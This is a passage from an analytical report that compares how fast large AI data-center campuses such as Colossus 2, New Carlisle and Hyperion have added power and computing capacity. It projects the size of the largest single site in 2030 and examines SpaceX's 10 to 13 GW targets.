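| June 15, 2026 | Colossus 2, 946 MW | Colossus 2, 1,112,000 H100e |
| October 19, 2026 | New Carlisle, 1,037 MW | No change |
| By November 30, 2026 | Colossus 2, 1,246 MW | Colossus 2, 1,475,000 H100e |

Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, needed more power than Colossus 1 for months after xAI announced its 100,000-chip cluster. By these estimates, Google got about 340 H100 equivalents of computing from each megawatt, less than half as much as xAI, so Colossus 1 took the computing record before the power record.

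New Carlisle held the power record the longest, for nearly 12 months. Colossus 2 then passed it by 36 MW, or 4%, a margin much too small to be sure about. The lead changes in October and November are no more certain. If xAI switched on its latest 300 MW before October 19, New Carlisle never regained the lead.

Fayetteville's second time in the lead lasted one day, but its start and end dates are both estimates, and an error of a day or two in either would erase or lengthen it. Its first time in the lead, which lasted ten weeks, is more believable but still shorter than the three-month error that Epoch AI allows.

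### What separates fast ramps from slow ones

A company can raise its ramp rate by working on more capacity at once or by finishing each building sooner. In a steady build-out, the two are linked:

capacity under construction = ramp rate × construction time

At Abilene, the first, third and fourth buildings each took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, so a rate of 55 MW a month implies 880 MW under construction at once. That is slightly more than the whole campus, so the formula is only approximate here, but Crusoe did work on most of the buildings at the same time. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to its first cluster in under eight months. At that speed, 75 MW a month requires only about 580 MW under construction. Faster construction also leaves less money tied up in unfinished buildings.

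Campuses that reused buildings clearly got power sooner. The two xAI campuses, both in former warehouses, reached first power in three and eight months, while every campus with new buildings took at least 15. If reuse made no difference, the chance that the two reused sites would be the fastest of the seven would be 1 in 21. But xAI also used rented turbines at both sites and accepted unusual legal risks. The two sites are therefore closer to one case than two, and they don't show how much of the speed came from reusing warehouses.

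xAI's newer work suggests that old buildings aren't the whole explanation. Minihard, which took only about five months, appears to be a new building. Knuhtsen and colleagues also report that xAI builds so quickly that it often identifies the power supply only while construction is under way.

Standard designs speed up a campus's growth less than one might expect. Amazon repeats a small building at New Carlisle and Microsoft opens very large ones in pairs at Fayetteville, yet the two campuses grew at almost the same rate after first power. Amazon's campus in Madison County, Mississippi, is the best reason not to credit the design. According to Epoch AI, it opened five buildings with 284 MW on June 23, 2025, the same day the first seven opened at New Carlisle. Both dates come from the same rule of thumb about finished roofs. A year later, Madison County still had 284 MW, while New Carlisle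 had 910 MW.

Amazon's two campuses had similar construction timelines for their first buildings and the same main customer, Anthropic, but Amazon had fewer buildings following the first group in Mississippi. In June 2026 only two more there had finished roofs, and Epoch AI doesn't expect them to run until March 2027. A repeated design makes a fast ramp possible, but a company still has to decide to build the next block, and Amazon may have preferred to put its chips in Indiana.

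How fast a campus ramped up depended more on whether its power supply was ready before the chips were than on the type of supply. Colossus 2 was the fastest and ran almost entirely on gas turbines, passing a gigawatt months before Musk announced its TVA link on November 29. Gas also powers the tents at Prometheus, but halls there were finished before the gas plants were. Prometheus, which uses both grid power and gas, added 44 MW a month, within the range of 39 to 55 MW for the three campuses on utility power that have grown since opening. xAI had power ready in time because it could rent turbines and truck them in, and Amazon because its grid had spare capacity.

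## What the ramp rates imply for the largest single site in 2030

The largest AI campus will probably have 4 to 7 GW of IT power at the end of 2030, roughly three to six times as much as Colossus 2 has now. That range is a judgment. Simple projections from the same starting point give anything from 2 to 37 GW:

| Projection | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The largest campus adds 90 MW a month | 4.6 GW | 5.7 GW |
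| The record doubles every ten months | 16 GW | 37 GW |
| Companies finish only what they have already started | 2.3 GW | 2.3 GW |

All three start from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW of IT power on November 30, 2026, which is 37 months before the start of 2030 and 49 months before the end of that year.

### Adding 90 MW every month

The simplest projection assumes that the largest campus keeps growing at about the rate Colossus 2 has managed so far:

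Start of 2030: 1,246 MW + 37 × 90 MW = 4,576 MW

End of 2030: 1,246 MW + 49 × 90 MW = 5,656 MW

At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the larger figure means 6.8 to 7.9 GW of facility power.

The largest site would reach 4.9 GW at the end of 2030 if it grew by 75 MW a month, which is Colossus 2's rate excluding its first cluster. At New Carlisle's rate of 40 MW a month, it would reach 3.2 GW.

The record for power at a single site has grown more slowly than Colossus 2. It rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 1,246 MW in November 2026, or 36 MW a month, because each new leader started from zero and took months to catch up. At that pace, the record would reach 3.0 GW in 2030. Reaching the projected 5.7 GW would therefore require one company to sustain, for four more years, a pace that no campus has yet kept up for much more than one year.

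On the other hand, straight-line forecasts have been too low before. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the record grew by about 15 MW a month. Extending that line in June 2025 would have given a forecast of about 660 MW for November 2026, roughly half of what xAI achieved.

### Doubling every ten months

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how fast the record for IT power was growing. It listed every occasion since mid-2024 when a campus surpassed all earlier ones, which gave six records, and fitted a line that assumes constant percentage growth. The record grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, which means it doubled every ten months. If that continues:

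Start of 2030: 1,246 MW × 2^(37/10) = 16,200 MW

End of 2030: 1,246 MW × 2^(49/10) = 37,200 MW

Six records are very few, and two of them are New Carlisle overtaking itself. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 1.9 to 2.7 times a year. It also ran 10,000 simulations that varied the power and date of each record within their likely errors, and the growth rates ranged from 1.5 to 2.9. Over four years, these differences become enormous:

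| Growth per year | Doubling time | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 20 months | 4.4 GW | 6.5 GW |
| 1.9 times | 13 months | 9.0 GW | 17 GW |
| 2.3 times | 10 months | 16 GW | 37 GW |
| 2.7 times | 8 months | 27 GW | 72 GW |

The two records set since Epoch AI fitted its line both fall below it. The line predicts 1,402 MW for the end of November, so Colossus 2 is 11% short, or about seven weeks late. Refitting the line with all eight records gives a doubling time of about 11 months and lowers the projection for the end of 2030 to 27 GW.

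A campus with 37 GW of IT power is very hard to imagine by 2030. It would cost $1.4 trillion at Epoch AI's estimate for Hyperion of about $38 million per megawatt. It would need about 45 GW from its power plants at a peak PUE of 1.2. Louisiana's generating capacity is less than 25 GW, judging by the claim that Entergy's 7.5 GW of new plants would increase it by more than 30%.

### The campuses already under construction

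The campuses that companies are building now suggest much slower growth. The table compares those that Epoch AI expects to set power records with the trend line for the same dates:

| Projected date | Campus | Projected IT power | Trend line | Share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 1,711 MW | 89% |
| January 2028 | Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 3,442 MW | 47% |
| March 2028 | New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 4,093 MW | 47% |
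| May 2028 | Mount Pleasant | 2,263 MW | 4,643 MW | 49% |

The trend line passes 2,263 MW at the end of June 2027, more than ten months before Microsoft is due to reach that level at Mount Pleasant. Epoch AI also fitted a line with a bend to the past and projected records. The bend fell exactly where the projections begin, and growth after it was only 1.5 times a year, or a doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI considers this at most weak evidence that growth will slow.

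This list can't show much beyond 2028, which is the main reason for caution. Epoch AI includes a planned campus only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being finished. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a company could break ground in 2028 on the campus that is largest in 2030. Only two entries in the September data are dated after 2028, and the larger is for 528 MW.

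New buildings can also appear on the list quickly. In June 2026, Epoch AI showed no growth at Colossus 2 after July, but by August Epoch AI had added a third building with 585 MW.

Extending the list's growth rate gives a more useful figure for 2030. The record would rise from 1,246 MW now to 2,263 MW in May 2028, an increase of 58 MW a month, and at that rate it would reach 4.1 GW at the end of 2030. The dates could slip, as they did for all five campuses that Epoch AI expected to reach a gigawatt in 2026.

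Companies have announced much larger campuses, including Meta's 5 GW plan for Hyperion. The Emirati company G42 plans a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with several American partners. A 2025 list by Epoch AI dates that campus to 2030, and Epoch AI's newer data shows OpenAI's part of it reaching 1 GW in January 2028. If several companies own the chips there, the campus would count as one site only because G42 operates it.

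The capacity of newly proposed data centers above 100 MW continued its record growth in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). The largest proposals would operate entirely off-grid.

The 2025 list also shows that such plans have had mixed results. It put Colossus 2 at about 1,560 MW by early or mid-2026, and the campus had 1,324 MW of facility power that June and 1,744 MW in November. Its figure of 700 MW for Fayetteville in 2026 was about right, but it put Mount Pleasant at 1,500 MW in 2026, and Microsoft has reached 443 MW there.

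### Why the projections disagree

At today's size, steady growth and exponential growth are nearly the same. Under exponential growth, the amount a campus adds each month depends on how large it already is:

monthly addition = current size × 0.693 ÷ doubling time

A 1,246 MW campus with a ten-month doubling time initially grows by 86 MW a month, almost the same rate as in the steady projection. The largest campus is still adding 90 MW a month in 2030 in the steady projection, whereas in the exponential one it is adding 1,100 MW a month at the start of that year and 2,600 MW a month at the end, equivalent to two campuses the size of today's Colossus 2 every month.

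The disagreement is about whether companies can keep speeding up construction at a single site. They have done so since 2024, partly by moving from converted warehouses to larger campuses and spending far more. But each further doubling requires twice as many electricians, transformers and power plants in one place.

Companies can also avoid that problem by building several campuses and linking them, as Microsoft does with Fairwater. Demand for computing could keep growing exponentially while the largest single site grows more slowly.

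These ramp rates imply that the largest single site in 2030 will draw 4 to 7 GW. The low end is close to what the current construction list gives when extended to 2030. The high end assumes that the record keeps doubling, but only every 20 months. A site above 10 GW would require a company to begin an exceptional project very soon. The largest site could also stay below 4 GW if companies prefer many campuses of 1 to 3 GW.

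### A 2025 forecast of 9 GW

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) made an earlier forecast that falls between the extremes, projecting that the largest system would need 9 GW in June 2030. Its data cover 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, a period when the power needs of the leading systems doubled about every year.

Their 9 GW figure is facility power, which corresponds to 6.4 to 7.5 GW of IT power. They estimated facility power from the number of chips when the owner had not published a figure, adding other computing equipment, cooling and power conversion losses.

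The 2030 estimate also depends on the exact doubling time. The largest system in March 2025 was Colossus 1, at about 300 MW. Doubling that every 12 months gives 11.4 GW by June 2030. Using the 13-month doubling time in one of the paper's headings gives 8.6 GW, which is closer to the published forecast.

So far the forecast has been too low. Doubling every 13 months from 300 MW gives about 920 MW of facility power for November 2026, but Colossus 2 had 1,744 MW. Part of the gap comes from the starting estimate, since Epoch AI's figures now imply that Colossus 1 had 389 MW at the start of the forecast period. Starting from 389 MW would still have given only about 1,190 MW.

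If the record doubled every 13 months from its current level, it would reach 16 GW of facility power by June 2030. Pilz and colleagues doubted that their trend could hold that long. They expected power to be the main constraint, noting that no existing industrial facility needs as much as 9 GW, and suggested that companies would respond by spreading training across several locations.

### Why computing capacity grows faster than power

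According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten. The most recent figures still fit the seven-month rate. Capacity grew from 100,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1,475,000 at Colossus 2 in November 2026, doubling every 6.9 months.

Computing capacity grows faster than power because chips are getting better. Capacity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, while power grows by a factor of 2.3, so each megawatt supports about 43% more computing every year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a similar figure, roughly 40% a year, for the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware.

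Pilz and colleagues found a slower improvement of 34% a year, measured in 16-bit arithmetic instead of the 8-bit arithmetic used for H100e. They attribute nearly all of the gain to new chips. Better cooling can add little more, because even cutting its power use to zero would save at most a sixth to a third of a site's power.

Efficiency rises in jumps when owners install a new generation:

| Campus | H100e per MW of IT power |
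|---|---|
| Google Papillion, August 2024 | 340 |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 720 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,184 |
| Hyperion, first phase (projected) | 2,539 |

A campus with 10 million H100e would need 8.4 GW of IT power with the chips at Colossus 2, but only 3.9 GW with those that Epoch AI expects at Hyperion. The sites now under construction therefore fall less far behind the trend in computing than in power. If computing doubles every seven months from today's record, the largest site would have 5.3 million H100e in January 2028. Hyperion's projected 4.1 million is 78% of that, while its power is less than half of the level expected from the power trend.

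If the seven-month trend continued to the end of 2030, the largest site would have 189 million H100e, 128 times as much as Colossus 2 has now. More efficient chips alone can't provide that increase. If efficiency improves by 43% a year until then, a 5.7 GW campus would hold about 29 million H100e, about 20 times today's record.

### SpaceX's 10 to 13 GW

SpaceX's targets for 2027 exceed most of these projections for a single site in 2030, but they are totals for the whole company. Musk has given several versions:

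- In August 2026, Musk "conservatively" aimed to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027 and possibly more than 10, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*.
- Musk also described a 20 GW portfolio of projects by the end of 2027, with about 15 GW expected after delays, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*.
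- On October 20, Musk said SpaceX could add about 10 GW on land in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026).
- By early November the estimate was about 13 GW, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

Some of these figures may count power and cooling without the chips.

SpaceX expected to have just over 2 GW by the end of 2026. Adding 10 GW in a year would require 833 MW a month, more than nine times the rate at Colossus 2. SemiAnalysis still believes the target is feasible, mainly because SpaceX builds quickly. In August it expected Minihard, the new building in Memphis, to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after the structure began to rise in March. SpaceX would need 20 to 22 buildings of that size to add 10 GW.

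SemiAnalysis strengthened its case in November, when it counted 3.6 GW under construction and had identified sites for more than 9 GW. If every building took five months, keeping 3.6 GW under construction continuously would deliver 8.6 GW a year, not far from the target.

But Minihard itself has probably taken longer. If it is Epoch AI's building 3, it had about 300 MW running by the end of November, more than eight months after work on the structure began. Epoch AI's forecast for the rest implies a total of about 11 months. At that pace, keeping 3.6 GW under construction would add only 3.9 GW a year. To add 10 GW a year, SpaceX would need about 9 GW under construction at once.

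Electricity is another weakness in the case. Knuhtsen and colleagues count a little over 8 GW of power under Musk's control, less than the capacity of the data centers they expect will open. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues acknowledge that SpaceX will have to search the whole country for land where permits are easy to get and gas is available. The October ruling that the turbines at Southaven are not mobile sources could make the quickest way to get power riskier at other sites.

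At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, a 10 GW site would cost $500 billion and a 13 GW site would cost $650 billion. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to help with financing and SpaceX to charge customers $30 million to $50 million per megawatt a year. It says this would pay back the investment in less than a year, but its own figures imply 12 to 20 months, excluding running costs. It also describes a 90-day cancellation right as a way to attract customers, but that right makes the revenue less certain for anyone lending to SpaceX.

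Morgan Stanley expects a slower expansion, to about 8 GW across the company in 2028 and 16 GW by 2030, according to NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*. SpaceX looks able to add several gigawatts in 2027. To add 10 GW, it would have to more than double its capacity under construction within months and find electricity for all of it.

SpaceX could meet its target without any single campus coming close to 10 GW. Colossus 2 has 79% of the IT power at SpaceX's two Memphis campuses, but the company is now also building at Starbase, its rocket site in Texas. SemiAnalysis expects another data center beside a planned chip factory in Grimes County, Texas. If SpaceX reached 16 GW by 2030 with a quarter to a half of it at one site, that site would have 4 to 8 GW.

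Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* describes the Starbase project as a 10 GW site that comes up for approval in December. But Epoch AI estimates $12 billion per gigawatt for everything except servers and chips, so $24 billion would pay for only about 2 GW. The 10 GW is probably the company-wide target.

The largest site SpaceX has proposed is Colossus 3, a 6 GW campus in Cochise County, Arizona. SpaceX says it would pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades there, according to Voltgrid News. If the 6 GW is facility power, the campus would have 4.3 to 5.0 GW of IT power, close to what the largest site would have in 2030 under steady growth.

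Finishing the campus by the end of 2030 would require a faster ramp than Colossus 2's. At 90 MW a month, even 4.3 GW would take four years, so the campus would need its first power by January 2027. At 198 MW a month, Colossus 2's rate in the spring of 2026, first power could come as late as March 2029.

### Deadlines for a site that starts now

A company that began clearing land in December 2026 would have about four years to reach 5 or 10 GW of IT power. The time left for the ramp depends on how quickly it gets to first power:

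| Time to first power | First power | Rate needed for 5 GW | Rate needed for 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months, as at Colossus 2 | August 2027 | 122 MW a month | 244 MW a month |
| 16 months, as at Abilene and New Carlisle | April 2028 | 152 MW a month | 303 MW a month |
| 30 months, as at Fayetteville | June 2029 | 263 MW a month | 526 MW a month |

Even the lowest of these rates is well above Colossus 2's average, and the company would have to keep it up for more than three years.

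A site with 5 to 10 GW of IT power would also need far more electrical equipment than any campus has today. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 5 GW of IT power requires 6 to 7 GW of supply, and 10 GW requires 12 to 14 GW. At Abilene's ratio of five main transformers per gigawatt, the 5 GW site would need 30 to 35 large transformers, and the 10 GW site would need 60 to 70.

The next table works backward from first power in April 2028 and from full capacity at the end of 2030, using delivery times from existing campuses and suppliers:

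| What the company must secure | Time it takes | Deadline for first power | Deadline for full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used or rented turbines | Up to 12 months | April 2027 | December 2029 |
| New aeroderivative turbines | 18–36 months | April 2025 – October 2026 | December 2027 – June 2029 |
| Large transformers | At least 18 months, judging by Abilene | October 2026 | June 2029 |
| Approval of major lines and substations | 37 months, as planned at Mount Pleasant | March 2025 | November 2027 |
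| Approval of new utility gas plants | 40–52 months, as planned for Hyperion | December 2023 – December 2024 | August 2026 – August 2027 |

These are the latest possible dates, because they leave no time to install and test the last computers after the power arrives.

Most of the deadlines for first power have already passed, so a company starting now would have to open on rented turbines, temporary transformers or spare grid capacity while it obtains a permanent supply. To reach 5 GW, it would need approval for its main lines and power plants by the second half of 2027. The 10 GW site has the same deadlines but needs twice as much of everything, and the company would compete for its last turbines with buyers whose orders manufacturers are already booking for 2031.

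The easier way to reach 5 GW by 2030 is to expand a campus whose power plants are already under way, and Hyperion is the best candidate. If Meta opens the first 1,632 MW there in January 2028, it would have to add 94 MW a month for the next three years to reach 5 GW, which is about Colossus 2's rate so far. But only three of the ten planned gas plants have known completion dates, the last in late 2029. If the other seven, agreed in March 2026, take as long from agreement to operation as the first three, many will not be ready until 2030 or 2031.
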